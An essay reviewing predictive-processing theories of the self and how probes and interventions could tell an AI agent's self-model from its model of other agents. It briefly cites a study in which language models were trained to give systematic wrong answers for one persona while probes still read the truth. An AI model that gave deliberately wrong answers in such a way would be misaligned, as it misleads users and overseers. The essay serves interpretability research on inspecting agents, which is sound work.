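A self-model can be hard to interpret because a value in it may be a target rather than an estimate of the agent's current state. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* treats interoceptive predictions, which concern the body's internal state, as set-points that drive the body's reflexes. Suppose the brain predicts a temperature of 37 °C when the body is at 36.2 °C. The error makes the person shiver until the body reaches 37 °C. An inspector who decoded 37 and checked it against a thermometer would conclude that the self-model was wrong by 0.8 °C, but the number was a target. To tell a target from an estimate, the inspector has to see whether the agent responds to the mismatch by changing its body to match the number or by revising the number to match its body.

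Immertreu and colleagues proposed giving a game-playing agent health points to track. Such an agent might come to represent both its current health and the level it tries to maintain, and these would need separate probes.

### Traits and courses of action

Hohwy and Michael place the self further from the body's surface than Seth and Tsakiris do. The low levels of their hierarchy cover movements that take a second or two, such as reaching for a cup. Higher levels cover activities that take days, such as preparing for an exam, and still higher ones cover traits that may last for decades, such as fastidiousness.

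People learn about their own traits partly by observing what they do. In one of Hohwy and Michael's examples, a person keeps moving closer to sources of classical music and away from other kinds of music. The pattern reveals a preference, and once the person's self-model includes it, they may decide to move to Vienna. To keep a self-model accurate, people also have to ignore accidents. Someone who loves ice cream but skips it one summer day need not revise their self-model, although if they ignored every exception, they would miss real changes.

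David Hume looked inward for a self and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, pain and pleasure. Hohwy and Michael think Hume looked at too short a timescale, like someone who sees snow and falling leaves but never sees a season. An inspector who probes an agent one step at a time could miss its model of itself for the same reason.

Looking only for slow-changing activity would not isolate the self-model, because the seasons change slowly too. A brain that represents both winter and its own introversion may represent them at similar levels. Lipson's laboratory had the same difficulty with its walking robot, because the floor stayed as constant as the body. Introversion differs from winter in that it affects sensation through the agent's own actions.

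Friston (2018) argues in *Am I Self-Conscious?* that an agent can predict the consequences of its actions only if its generative model extends ahead in time, a property he calls temporal thickness. The agent imagines several courses of action and chooses the one it expects to leave it least surprised. Active-inference theorists call each of these courses a "policy", a different meaning from the one used in reinforcement learning. Expected surprise covers both uncertainty and unwelcome outcomes, so the agent would favor switching on the light in a dark room, which provides information, and avoid looking straight at the sun, which is harmful.

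In a predictive-processing agent, predicting its own behaviour and deciding what to do are closely connected. Hohwy and Michael argue that an agent that expects to go on existing will also expect to act in the ways that have kept its prediction errors low. MuZero's policy output similarly both predicts the agent's actions and helps choose them.

### The system's own precision

The most abstract proposal is *A Beautiful Loop*, a 2025 theory of consciousness by the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen with Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen describes three parts of the theory. First, the brain builds a unified model of reality. Second, possible interpretations of sensory input compete to enter the model, and those that have high precision and fit what is already there get in. Third, the model feeds back into the process that created it. A "hyper-model"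 tracks how much weight the system gives each signal and how its levels relate to one another.

In the rubber-hand calculation, the brain merges vision and proprioception, giving vision a weight of 0.94 and proprioception 0.06. A body model represents the hand's position, whereas a hyper-model would represent the two weights.

*Losing Ourselves* has a more limited version of the idea, in which the self-model tracks how well the system can control what happens to its body. The system uses this estimate to decide how much confidence to place in each course of action. The self-model again represents the system's own performance, but this information has an obvious practical use, and the theory remains close to Seth's emphasis on regulation.

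Laukkonen's evidence for the loop is indirect. Communication between brain regions breaks down under anaesthetics and when experienced meditators enter a state without consciousness. This suggests that consciousness depends on information being shared widely, which other theories also predict. The breakdown doesn't show that any of the shared information is about precision. Laukkonen accepts that the loop is the hardest part of the theory to test and that its mathematics needs more work.

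### Self-models that are wrong, or that make themselves right

A self-model can influence the behaviour it predicts. Hohwy and Michael describe a patient with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. When researchers told the right hemisphere to leave the room, the patient got up. When they asked the left hemisphere why, the patient said it was to get a soda, and then went and got one. The patient was wrong about the reason for standing up, but the prediction in that explanation came true.

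Hohwy and Michael think a milder version of this loop helps make human self-models accurate. Children use a model of what people are like to make sense of the adults around them, and gradually come to fit it themselves. Similarly, an adult whom others call generous may become more generous.

If a decoded self-prediction matches what an agent later does, the self-model may have been accurate from the start, or it may have caused the agent to act as predicted. Only intervening on the prediction can distinguish the two.

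Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stresses how inaccurate a useful self-model can be. In the essay series *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), Byrnes starts from the premise that the brain learns by prediction. It can learn to predict its own processing, so it builds an intuitive model of that processing, just as it does of falling objects. This kind of learning does not guarantee that the model matches the real mechanism. For example, many people have a strong sense of an inner agent that summons thoughts and directs attention, although no single part of the brain does this. Byrnes thinks people can also arrive at different self-models of the same underlying machinery, which may help explain trances and the changes some long-term meditators report.

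Byrnes also argues that a self-model shapes motivation less than people suppose. If motivation comes largely from innate drives and learned rewards, a person who stops believing in an inner agent will still get hungry and want to be liked. Hohwy and Michael give the self-model a larger role, because in their account it constantly influences action. The soda example gives them only limited support, because it shows a self-description leading to one small errand, not determining what people want. Byrnes's account implies that an inspector could decode a clear and consistent picture of an AI agent's motives that had little to do with the processes that drive it.

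### Being a model and having one

Friston's theory applies to more than brains. He argues that anything that keeps returning to its characteristic states behaves as if it were minimising surprise and gathering evidence for its own existence. A drop of oil in water does this by keeping its shape, whereas a drop of ink disperses. Limanowski and Blankenburg connect this idea with the good regulator theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system becomes a model of that system. They conclude that an agent *is* a model of its world. *Dynamical Relations in the Self-Pattern* also describes the organism as being the model, not merely "having" one.

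The main objection is that being a model of one's surroundings is different from having a model of oneself. A biologist could learn something about water from a fish's streamlined body. But the fish can have that shape without representing it internally or using such a representation to decide where to swim. If being well adapted were enough for a self-model, every surviving organism would have one, and there would be no point in looking inside an agent to check for one.

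Friston replies by separating "viruses" from "vegans". A virus's responses to its surroundings can be described as inference, but it never considers what would happen if it acted differently. A vegan can imagine several futures and choose among them, and Friston reserves agency and self-consciousness for systems of this kind. An inspector can therefore test whether an agent represents the outcomes of actions it has not taken, instead of using mere survival as the criterion.

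The condition may still be too weak. The Sokoban network planned box routes even with no agent on the board, so a system can work out what moves would achieve without representing who makes them. It helps to add Friston's requirement that a generative model with a concept of self must distinguish self from non-self and from other agents. He suggests that a creature with no need to model other minds might never form the concept.

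Hohwy and Michael argue instead that a brain has to learn a self-model to predict well. iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* describes the boundary that Hohwy draws around the mind. Everything beyond the sense organs, including most of the body, is outside that boundary, and the brain can only infer what is there. A self-model in this sense is something the brain has and builds from evidence, and it can be wrong.

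This answer works well for a brain, which cannot observe its own motives directly, but less well for an agent like Dreamer, whose world model receives each action as an input and so does not have to explain it. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect Dreamer's world model to include a model of the agent's body, but no reason to expect a model of the agent's traits.

### What an inspector should find

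Each of these theories suggests what a probe should be able to read and which intervention should change the agent's behaviour, though none specifies a probe.

| Theory | What a probe should read | What an intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| Limanowski and Blankenburg; Apps and Tsakiris | The probability that a seen object is part of the body | Raising it should make the agent treat the object as its own |
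| Seth and Tsakiris | Targets for internal quantities, and distance from them | Raising a target should make the agent act to reach it |
| Hohwy and Michael | Slow-changing dispositions that predict actions across many tasks | Changing one should alter behaviour in all those tasks |
| Friston | Expected outcomes of actions not yet taken | Making one outcome look worse should change the choice |
| Laukkonen | The weight given to each signal | Changing the represented weight should change how much the signal counts |
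| Byrnes | A simplified picture of the agent's own processing | Changing it should affect self-descriptions more than goals |

If Apps and Tsakiris are right that no region specialises in the self, failing to find a separate "self" module would not be evidence against their theory. An inspector would have to look wherever the agent combines information from its senses. *Synthesizing the temporal self* links the sense of agency to predictions based on one's own movements, body ownership to predictions of interoceptive and proprioceptive signals, and self-recognition to predictions of what one's own body will look or sound like. An inspector could disrupt one type of prediction at a time and check whether only the matching ability suffers.

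The theories that rely on precision also make numerical predictions. In the rubber-hand example, suppose an experimenter adds noise to a robot's joint sensors, so that the standard deviation of the felt position rises from 4 cm to 8 cm, and the robot takes the extra noise into account. If the robot always assumes a common cause, its estimate of its hand's position barely changes, from 14.1 cm to 14.8 cm. If it instead infers the probability of a common cause from the evidence, the added noise makes the 15 cm gap much less surprising, so that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.94 and the estimated position moves from 2.8 cm to 13.9 cm.

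## How do predictive-processing theories separate one's own actions from those of others?

Someone watching another person reach for a cup can predict the movement using much the same knowledge they would use to reach for it themselves. Many predictive-processing theorists therefore think the brain uses one generative model both for acting and for watching others act. This saves it from learning everything twice, but the brain needs more than the explanation "a reach for the cup" to determine whose reach it is. It might compare predicted feedback with actual feedback, give sensation less weight (lower precision) while it acts, or keep a separate variable for agency (who is acting).

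### Two birds with one model

*A Duet for one* (Friston and Frith, 2015) describes the extreme case of sharing, in which each brain explains the signals it produces and the signals it receives in the same way. Two brains that try to predict each other can then avoid an apparent regress, in which each brain's model of the other would have to include the other's model of it, and so on.

Friston and Frith simulated two songbirds that had identical generative models. In each model, a slow chaotic process controlled a faster one, which set the pitch and loudness of the song. Each bird predicted both the sound of the song and the sensations from its own vocal organ.

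A bird sang when the errors from its vocal organ had high precision, because reflexes then moved the organ to cancel them. When the precision was low, the organ stayed still and the bird used its predictions only to follow what it heard. The companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, gives the logarithms of the precisions for the vocal organ and hearing as −8 and 2 in a listening bird, and 0 and −2 in a singing bird. Switching from listening to singing therefore multiplied the precision for the vocal organ by e⁸ ≈ 3,000 and divided the precision for hearing by e⁴ ≈ 55.

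A singing bird has to give less weight to what it hears because its own song reaches it slightly late. When Friston and Frith did not reduce that weight, the bird kept reacting to the delay and its song lost its structure.

The simulated birds took turns singing for two seconds each. When they couldn't hear each other, they started from different random states and their songs stayed unrelated. When they could, the listener's internal states matched the singer's almost immediately, and the listener continued the song from where the singer had stopped. In another simulation, one bird started with a simpler song than the other, and their models converged over 32 exchanges.

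In Friston and Frith's simulation of singing birds, the states that describe the song don't indicate which bird is singing. They call the birds' expectations "without agency". Only the precisions indicate which bird is singing, so a probe on the song states could decode the song but couldn't identify whose it was.

But Friston and Frith set the precisions themselves, on a fixed schedule, so the birds never had to work out whose turn it was. Friston and Frith acknowledge that a fuller model would need beliefs about when to listen and when to talk. The birds also never sang at the same time, so they didn't face the harder task of separating their own sound from an overlapping one.

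### Comparing feedback, or turning it down

In the comparator model, people distinguish their own actions from those of others by comparing sensation with a prediction made from the efference copy. According to *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, the worse the feedback fits the prediction, the less people feel that they caused it. The model correctly implies that people may disown an effect of their own action if it comes later than they expected. It also implies that they will claim an effect they didn't cause if it happens to match the prediction.

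Supporters of the comparator also use it to explain sensory attenuation, the tendency to feel self-made sensations as weaker than others, which is why people can hardly tickle themselves. In the force-matching task, a device presses on a person, who must then reproduce the force. People who press directly on themselves push harder than people who control a robot that does the pressing, presumably because the self-made force feels weaker. *Sensory Attenuation and Agency in Cooperative and Individual Contexts* describes the hypothesis that other people's actions trigger no efference copy. If so, attenuation could serve as a cue that a sensation is one's own.

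In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) object that a prediction error is not a percept, so it is unclear why a small error should make a touch feel weak. The size of the error also doesn't seem to matter much, since one experiment found the same attenuation whether or not people could predict the sensation. The finding hardest to explain with a comparator is that people also feel an experimenter's touches less strongly while they are moving, and even up to 400 milliseconds before they start, even though no motor command predicts those touches.

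Brown and colleagues propose that the brain has to lower the precision of sensation to move the body. In active inference, a movement begins as a prediction that the body is already somewhere else, which conflicts with sensory input. Suppose the brain predicts with a precision of 1 that the hand has moved 10 cm, while sensory input with a precision of 4 indicates 0 cm. The precision-weighted estimate is then 2 cm, and little of the prediction is left to drive the reflexes. If the brain cuts the sensory precision to 0.25, the estimate is 8 cm and the arm moves. Everything felt during the movement gets less weight, including touches from outside.

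In simulations, this account closely reproduced the force-matching results. When Brown and colleagues removed the attenuation and raised the precision of higher-level beliefs to compensate, the simulated person judged forces accurately but falsely believed that something else was acting against them. People with schizophrenia also match forces more accurately than others, and some believe that an outside agent controls their actions.

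Precision alone is still a poor way to identify which sensations an agent has caused. If moving also dampens touches from outside, attenuation shows only that the agent is moving. The force-matching simulation needed something more specific. In the version in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013), the model represents internally generated force as a separate cause. The researchers started each movement by giving the model a prior belief that this cause was about to rise.

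Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, think the comparator is only part of the explanation. It may produce an automatic feeling of having acted, but a judgement about who acted also depends on context and background beliefs. A person who presses a light switch just as the power returns to the whole street may feel for a moment that they turned on the lights, and then conclude that they didn't.

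### A shared hierarchy with an agency estimate

*A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018) adds an explicit variable for agency to a shared model. The system writes and recognises handwritten digits. Its top level represents groups of similar ways to write a digit, and the next level represents particular sequences of strokes and their timing. Below these, one level handles vision and another moves a simulated pen. The upper levels do the same job whether the system is writing or watching.

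In active inference, a strong prediction of a movement causes that movement, so a system that uses the same representations for perception and action would copy any digit it recognised. Kahl and Kopp compare this to echopraxia, a condition in which patients automatically imitate other people. To prevent this copying, they add an intention signal that selects a group of sequences, raises its probability and allows the pen to move.

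The system then estimates agency in two steps. It first scores how well the strokes it sees, s′, match the strokes it intended, s:

m = ι(s′, s) · exp[−(Δt′ − Δt)² / 2π²]

The function ι compares the shapes and gives a value between 0 and 1. The second factor lowers the score if the observed timing Δt′ differs from the expected timing Δt. Kahl and Kopp call π a precision, but here it sets the width of the time window, so a larger π allows a longer delay.

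The system then moves its running estimate of agency, â, part of the way towards the new score:

â_new = â + K(m − â), where K = F / (F + π)

F is the sequence level's free energy, which is high when that level's predictions fail. If F = 1 and π = 3, then K = 0.25, and a score of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.625. One bad match therefore only partly offsets a history of good ones, although the estimate changes faster when the system is predicting badly.

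Kahl and Kopp trained the system on one person's handwriting, left out every 4, and ran four simulations:

| What the system did | What it saw | Free energy of the sequence level | Agency estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | A 5 | Fell | – |
| Watched | A 4, which was new to it | Stayed high | – |
| Wrote a 9 | The 9 it was writing | Fell, apart from a spike | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
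| Wrote a 1 | A 3 | Stayed high | Ended near 0.2 |

The spike came from a pen movement that the system had not predicted. The system then switched to a similar way of writing the same digit. In the last simulation, the estimate rose a little because a 1 and a 3 begin with similar strokes.

The estimate was 0.2 even though the system was writing a 1 and the feedback from its pen was correct. That feedback does not reach the sequence level directly, so the estimate depends on vision. A low value means that the visible strokes differ from the intended ones, though the system may still be acting.

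Kahl and Kopp acknowledge that an intention signal they supply from outside controls whether the system writes or watches. They found that without this signal, small deviations could make the system switch to a different digit, and they suggest that higher levels of a larger hierarchy might provide the signal. The system therefore checks whether what it sees fits an intention it was given, but doesn't have to infer whether it had one. They report the estimate only for the two simulations in which the system was writing. No simulation tested whether the system would wrongly attribute to itself the strokes of another writer producing the same digit at the same time. Each simulation gives the same result every time, so the results show how the mechanism behaves but not how reliable it is.

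They also anticipate the criticism that the estimate only tags an action. An inspector could easily read and change this single number, but in these simulations it doesn't affect what the system writes. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with a related quantity, a sense of control based on how well its predictions have been working. This sense of control affects how the agent controls its later actions. However, an agent can lose control because its surroundings are unpredictable, so this quantity doesn't identify who acted.

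### A robot in front of a mirror

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) tested whether a robot that had never seen a mirror could tell if it was causing the movement it saw. The robot, a humanoid called TIAGo with a seven-jointed arm, faced a mirror, a similar robot or a person. It waved its hand left and right, pausing at random so that its movements had no regular rhythm.

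The robot's software follows these steps:

1. It finds the largest moving patch in the camera image and records where the patch is and which directions the motion takes.
2. A neural network estimates the probability that the arm's movement caused this motion. The robot had trained this network earlier, by watching its own arm without a mirror.
3. Another network predicts from the joint angles where the hand should appear in the image. In front of a new mirror the prediction is badly wrong, so the robot collects up to 200 examples, keeping only those that the network in step 2 accepts as its own effects, and retrains.
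4. The robot resumes waving and adds up the evidence that it is causing what it sees.

Apart from terms that don't depend on the error, each new image adds this amount to the evidence:

−½ eᵀΣ⁻¹e + ln p(caused by own movement)

Here e is the distance between the predicted and observed positions of the hand, and Σ is the variance the robot expects. An error of one standard deviation contributes −0.5 to the total, and an error of four contributes −8. The larger error makes the image exp(7.5) ≈ 1,800 times less probable as an effect of the robot's own movement, so even a brief delay by a partner who is copying the robot greatly lowers the total. The robot finally rescales and smooths the total to get a probability that the movement is its own.

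Lanillos and colleagues ran ten trials at each of ten positions in front of the mirror, and the robot recognised itself in all 100. They ran another 100 trials with the other robot, which made the same movements with different random pauses. The first robot found no relation it could learn, so its errors stayed large and it classified the movement as not its own. It also classified the movement correctly whenever a person tried to copy it.

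The task was narrow because only one thing moved in the image and the robot already had a model of the kind of motion its arm produces. It had no model of another agent, so "other" meant only that the self explanation had failed. Lanillos and colleagues expect the robot to mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself. They also say it cannot pass the original mirror test, in which an animal must use its reflection to find a mark on its body, because the robot never learned how touch relates to what it sees in the mirror.

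In the "double comparator" design, prediction errors first adjust the robot's model of its body, and a separate process then uses the remaining errors to judge who is acting. This judgement comes too late to protect the body model. In some trials, the robot's estimate of its own arm shifted towards the hand of the person or other robot, and the robot moved its arm to match. Kahl and Kopp had to block the same unwanted imitation with an intention signal. In the mirror experiment, the probability of being the agent only determines when the test stops.

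### Will a learner keep self and other apart?

These models share a code because their designers built them that way. An agent might learn a different arrangement from experience, and two writers on AI safety disagree about which one.

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, expects representations of oneself and others to overlap considerably. A world model that compresses its input well should have one concept of eating, or of being in pain, that applies to anyone. Separate concepts for oneself and others would take at least twice the storage and data. On this view, an efficient learner should develop mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same.

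Millidge then argues that shared codes for self and other lead to empathy. The brain learns to predict reward from the states of its world model. If "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" have similar codes, a reward predictor that has learned to assign low reward to the first will also assign low reward to the second, even if the agent's rewards are entirely selfish.

Byrnes, in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), replies with an analogy to tofu and feta. They look alike and a fork picks up either, but once people have tasted feta, liking tofu no longer makes them like it. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to eating tofu himself and watching a friend eat it. He tastes, chews and gets full when he eats, but stays hungry when he watches. A learner that predicts well must represent that difference, and its reward predictor will soon learn to use it. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy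 seeing someone else hugged, but experience would correct the mistake.

Byrnes expects some overlap between the neural codes for self and other. He accepts that the neurons for "tofu" are probably active whoever is eating, and that people routinely simulate one another. But he thinks this overlap isn't enough to make people care about each other, and that caring requires mechanisms that evolved for the purpose.

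In the comments on the post, Jan Kulveit suggested that empathy might arise differently, because a brain is the best available simulator of another brain and running the simulation may activate some of the same bodily and motivational processes. Byrnes replied that people can use an analogy and still keep track of where it fails. Another commenter gave an example that supports Byrnes's point, in which a player who wins at the last moment can imagine the opponent's dismay quite accurately and be delighted by it.

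Another objection was that in a very social environment, other people's welfare often predicts one's own, so a learner might come to value it without any special mechanism. Byrnes replied that people drop other childhood habits once they stop being useful. For example, he was forbidden to drive as a child but started driving without hesitation when he was old enough.

Byrnes himself raised the hardest case for his view, that he still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He suggests the brain barely corrects such errors because they do so little harm. If a flash of movement has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, tensing up every time means about 50 needless flinches for each useful one, which is still worthwhile. In April 2026 Byrnes added that some bodily reactions can sustain themselves. Expecting to feel disgust can cause disgust, which then seems to confirm the expectation,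 so the error never gets corrected. He maintains that the brain's main system for motivation doesn't work this way.

Both sides argue mostly from everyday examples and from how learning algorithms work in general. Millidge also cites rats that give up food if getting it would shock another rat, but an evolved mechanism would explain that equally well. Byrnes has the better case about a learner that keeps getting feedback. His argument is weaker for an agent that stops learning after training, or that has rarely seen its own outcomes differ from another's, because nothing would correct the overlap.

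### Three possible codes

Suppose a network represents an action a with a vector c(a). The theories allow for three ways of representing the same action by someone else:

| Code | Own action | Another's action | Vectors needed for 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | c(a) | c(a) | 100 |
| Shared, with an agency marker | c(a) + m | c(a) | 101 |
| Separate | c(a) | d(a) | 200 |

In Friston and Frith's model, the same states represent a song whether the agent or another is singing, and precision distinguishes the agent's own actions from the other's. Kahl and Kopp's system uses an estimate, â, to mark whether an action is its own. None of these writers expects fully separate codes for self and other. Millidge mentions such codes only to explain why they would be wasteful.

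Byrnes's position is somewhere between a marker and separate codes, and a marker alone may not be enough. Suppose a selfish agent should value its own meal at +1, its own pain at −1, and another agent's meal or pain at 0. If it computes value as a weighted sum of its activity, w · h, then the zeros require w · c(meal) = 0 and w · c(pain) = 0. Adding the marker m then gives the agent's own meal and its own pain the same value, w · m. To tell them apart, the agent must either compute value nonlinearly, which can combine the marker with the action, or have partly separate codes for the outcomes that affect it. A network could therefore share its code for how a fork moves and still have separate codes for who gets fed.

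## What would show that a probe reads a self-model and not a model of other agents?

A probe trained on labels for an agent's own goal may instead read another agent's goal, or a mixture of the two, depending on how the network combines information about the agents. An inspector can find out which it reads only by testing it in scenes where the agents' goals differ.

### Two agents in one vector

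Suppose a network summarises a scene with two agents as:

h = A·x_self + B·x_other

Here x_self and x_other contain what the network represents about each agent, such as its position. The columns of the matrices A and B are directions in the network's activity. If no column is a linear combination of the others, one linear probe can recover x_self and another can recover x_other. The directions don't have to be at right angles. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) shows that without noise, any two directions work as long as they aren't parallel.

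When h is noisy, overlap between the two directions makes the estimate of x_self less precise. Suppose there is one number per agent, and the two directions have length 1 and cosine c between them. If every component of h has independent noise of variance σ², the best unbiased linear estimate of x_self has variance σ²/(1 − c²). This variance is σ² when the directions are at right angles and 5.3 times as large when c = 0.9.

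If A = B, then h = A·(x_self + x_other), so the network holds only the sum of the two positions. Suppose the agent stands on square 2 of a corridor and another agent on square 7. The sum is 9, and it stays 9 if they switch places. A code with one unit per square would show that squares 2 and 7 are occupied, but not which agent is on which. In both cases, no probe can recover from h who is where, because h doesn't contain that information. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the "superposition catastrophe". For example, a network that adds up the features red, green, apple and pear represents a red apple and a green pear the same way as a green apple and a red pear.

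Adding a marker m for "self" to this total doesn't help, because A·x_self + m + A·x_other is the same vector whichever agent the marker was meant for. A marker of the form c(a) + m works when the network represents one action at a time. When it represents two agents at once, it also has to encode which value the marker belongs to.

A network can store its own position and another agent's in separate slots, h₁ = A·x_self + m and h₂ = A·x_other, where m marks the network's own slot. A probe then finds the slot that contains m and reads the position there. Both slots use the same A, so whatever the network learns about one agent's position carries over to the other's.

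Alternatively, the network can multiply each value by a vector for its role. Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for self and (1, −1) for other. Positions 2 and 7 then give:

2·(1, 1) + 7·(1, −1) = (9, −5)

If the agents change places, the result is (9, 5) instead of (9, −5), so the code still distinguishes which agent is where. Half the sum of the two components is the agent's own position, (9 − 5)/2 = 2, and half their difference is the other's, (9 + 5)/2 = 7. This is the code with separate directions again, with the role vectors as A and B. But each component depends on both agents' positions, so an inspector who examined one unit at a time would find no "self" unit.

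The brain seems to use combinations of this kind. Wittmann, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Basis functions for complex social decisions in dorsomedial frontal cortex*, showed 56 people their own score, a partner's score and two opponents' scores in random order. Some signals in the frontal cortex tracked combinations such as the first two scores minus the last two, regardless of whose scores they were. Other signals tracked particular players.

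Language models attach markers at separate positions in the text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave a model sentences saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model adds matching "binding vectors" to its activity at each name and the country that goes with it. Exchanging the countries' binding vectors lowered accuracy from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Exchanging the names' vectors too restored it to 97% and 99%.

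An apparent "self" marker could, however, mean "mentioned first". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that changing a direction that encodes order of mention makes models swap which attribute goes with which entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two further mechanisms that don't rely on order, so changing one marker may leave another mechanism intact.

### Cases of disagreement

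If an agent shares its goal with another agent in 800 of 1,000 scenes, a probe that reads only the other agent's goal will still score 80% when tested on the first agent's own goal. It will score 0% on the 200 scenes where the goals differ.

A high overall score also doesn't rule out a shared code for the two agents' goals. Suppose there are two possible goals, which the network codes as +1 and −1, and the probe reads the sum of the two agents' codes. When the agents agree, the sum is +2 or −2 and the probe is always right. When they disagree, the sum is 0 and the probe is right half the time. If they agree in 80% of cases, its overall score is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. A probe that reads the agent's own goal with a 10% error rate also scores 90% overall, but it scores 90% on the disagreements instead of 50%.

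The same imbalance can distort training. If the other agent's goal is easier to read, a probe may learn to read that goal instead, because it matches the agent's own 80% of the time. Drawing the two goals independently prevents this, because the other agent's goal then carries no information about the agent's own. With two equally likely goals, the agents then agree in half the scenes.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used disagreements this way. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice prompts to predict Alice's answers, and tested them on Bob prompts, using only questions on which Alice's and Bob's answers would differ. An AUROC of 1 means that a probe matched Alice's answers, and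 0 means that it matched Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually matched Alice's answers, even though the models were giving Bob's.

During training, the labels for "what the model will answer" and "what is true" were the same, and the probes mostly learned to read the truth. An inspector looking for an agent's own beliefs therefore has to distinguish them from both the facts and other agents' beliefs.

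Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave every statement two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether a character believed it. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in front of Noor or out of Noor's sight. Probes could predict the truth label from many of the language model's attention heads (the parts that move information between words). Most heads held no readable information about the character's belief, but probes predicted the belief label with more than 80% accuracy from some heads in the middle layers. A probe could also read both labels at once from some heads. The researchers treat the truth label as the model's own belief. Stories that hid the swap from the model would better test whether the probe reads that belief, because the model's belief and the truth could then differ.

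### A battery of tests

A probe might output "red" or "blue" as an agent's own goal. The table shows what should happen if the probe perfectly reads the agent's own goal, the other agent's goal, or the sum of the two.

| Test | Own goal | Other's goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the probe on the other's goal where the two differ | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Exchange two differing goals | Output switches to the agent's new goal | Output switches to the other's new goal | No change |
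| Change only the agent's own goal | Output changes | No change | Sum changes |
| Change only the other's goal | No change | Output changes | Sum changes |
| Edit activity along the probe's direction | The agent's own behaviour changes | Its predictions about the other change | Both change |

Real networks rarely fit one column exactly. Training a probe w on one agent and testing it on the other measures how w aligns with B. The probe transfers if w · B is positive, scores at chance if it is zero, and gives reversed answers if it is negative.

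Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 people who steered an avatar to chase fleeing prey. The ten directions that captured 71% of the variation in the neurons' maps of the avatar's position captured only 12% of the variation in their maps of the prey that people caught. Yet a decoder trained to tell whether the avatar was on the left or right of the screen scored 73% on that prey. On the prey they didn't catch, it scored 32%, which is below chance, so its answers were mostly reversed. Good transfer therefore shows that two codes overlap, but doesn't show that they are the same code.

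The game may account for part of these figures, because a player chasing one prey is often on the same side of the screen as it, and perhaps on the opposite side from the prey they ignore. Balancing the positions would help settle this. Some real overlap would still be unsurprising. Johnston and colleagues argue that partly overlapping codes are a compromise, since separate directions prevent mix-ups while shared ones let what is learned about one case apply to another. An inspector therefore shouldn't require the directions to be at right angles before accepting that an agent represents itself separately.

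Exchanging x_self and x_other changes h by (A − B)·(x_other − x_self), which is zero when A = B. Exchanging the agents' roles is also useful. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) did this in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*. They paired 20 people so that one of each pair was more willing than the other to wait for a larger reward. In a brain scanner, each person chose sometimes for themselves and sometimes as their partner would. When people chose for themselves, a lower region of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked their own preferences and a region above it tracked their partner's. When they chose for their partner, the lower region tracked the partner's preferences and the upper region tracked their own.

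The lower region tracked the preferences that the person was currently acting on. Without the second condition, it would have looked like a "self" region. Most artificial agents act only on their own goals, so we can't tell whether a probe reads the agent's own goals or the goals the agent is currently acting on until we give the agent someone else's goal to pursue.

Testing an agent beside its identical twin removes differences in appearance, as in the humanoid experiment described earlier. If a probe for "self" works when the agent is beside a person but fails when it is beside its twin, the probe was probably reading appearance. The twin needs its own hidden state and must not move in step with the agent.

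Experimenters can also change what one agent knows while holding the other's knowledge fixed. In *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, people judged whether there were more red or blue dots, and their partner could see only some of the evidence. Evidence hidden from the partner should change a person's own judgement but not their estimate of the partner's. In the reverse test, where the partner's goal changes, the agent has to see some evidence of the change. Otherwise, its activity will stay the same whatever it encodes.

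### Editing one agent at a time

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a precise way to score edits to a language model's activity, using facts the model has stored. They replace the part of the activity that supposedly encodes Paris's continent with the same part from a text about Tokyo. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the model then places Paris in Asia. The Isolate score is the share in which its other answers stay the same, for example that people in Paris speak French. The final score is the average of the two.

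For an agent's own goal, Cause would measure how often the agent pursues the new goal after the edit, and Isolate would measure how often its predictions about the other agent stay the same. The average alone isn't enough, because an edit that changes both agents' goals (1 on Cause, 0 on Isolate) and an edit that does nothing (0 on Cause, 1 on Isolate) both average 0.5.

The size of the edit also matters. In *MIB* (2025), replacing a model's entire activation vector failed to isolate a city's country from its other attributes, but replacing a smaller set of learned directions worked well in the middle layers. Huang and colleagues warn that some pairs of attributes may not be separable, which would itself reveal how the model organises its knowledge. If no edit can change an agent's own goal without changing its model of the other agent's goal, the agent probably uses the same representation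 for both.

Zhu and colleagues' edits show why the second score is needed. They pushed the model's activity along the direction for a false statement that the character believes. Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where the character had missed the change, but fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the character had seen it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making the model more likely to assume that any character is mistaken.

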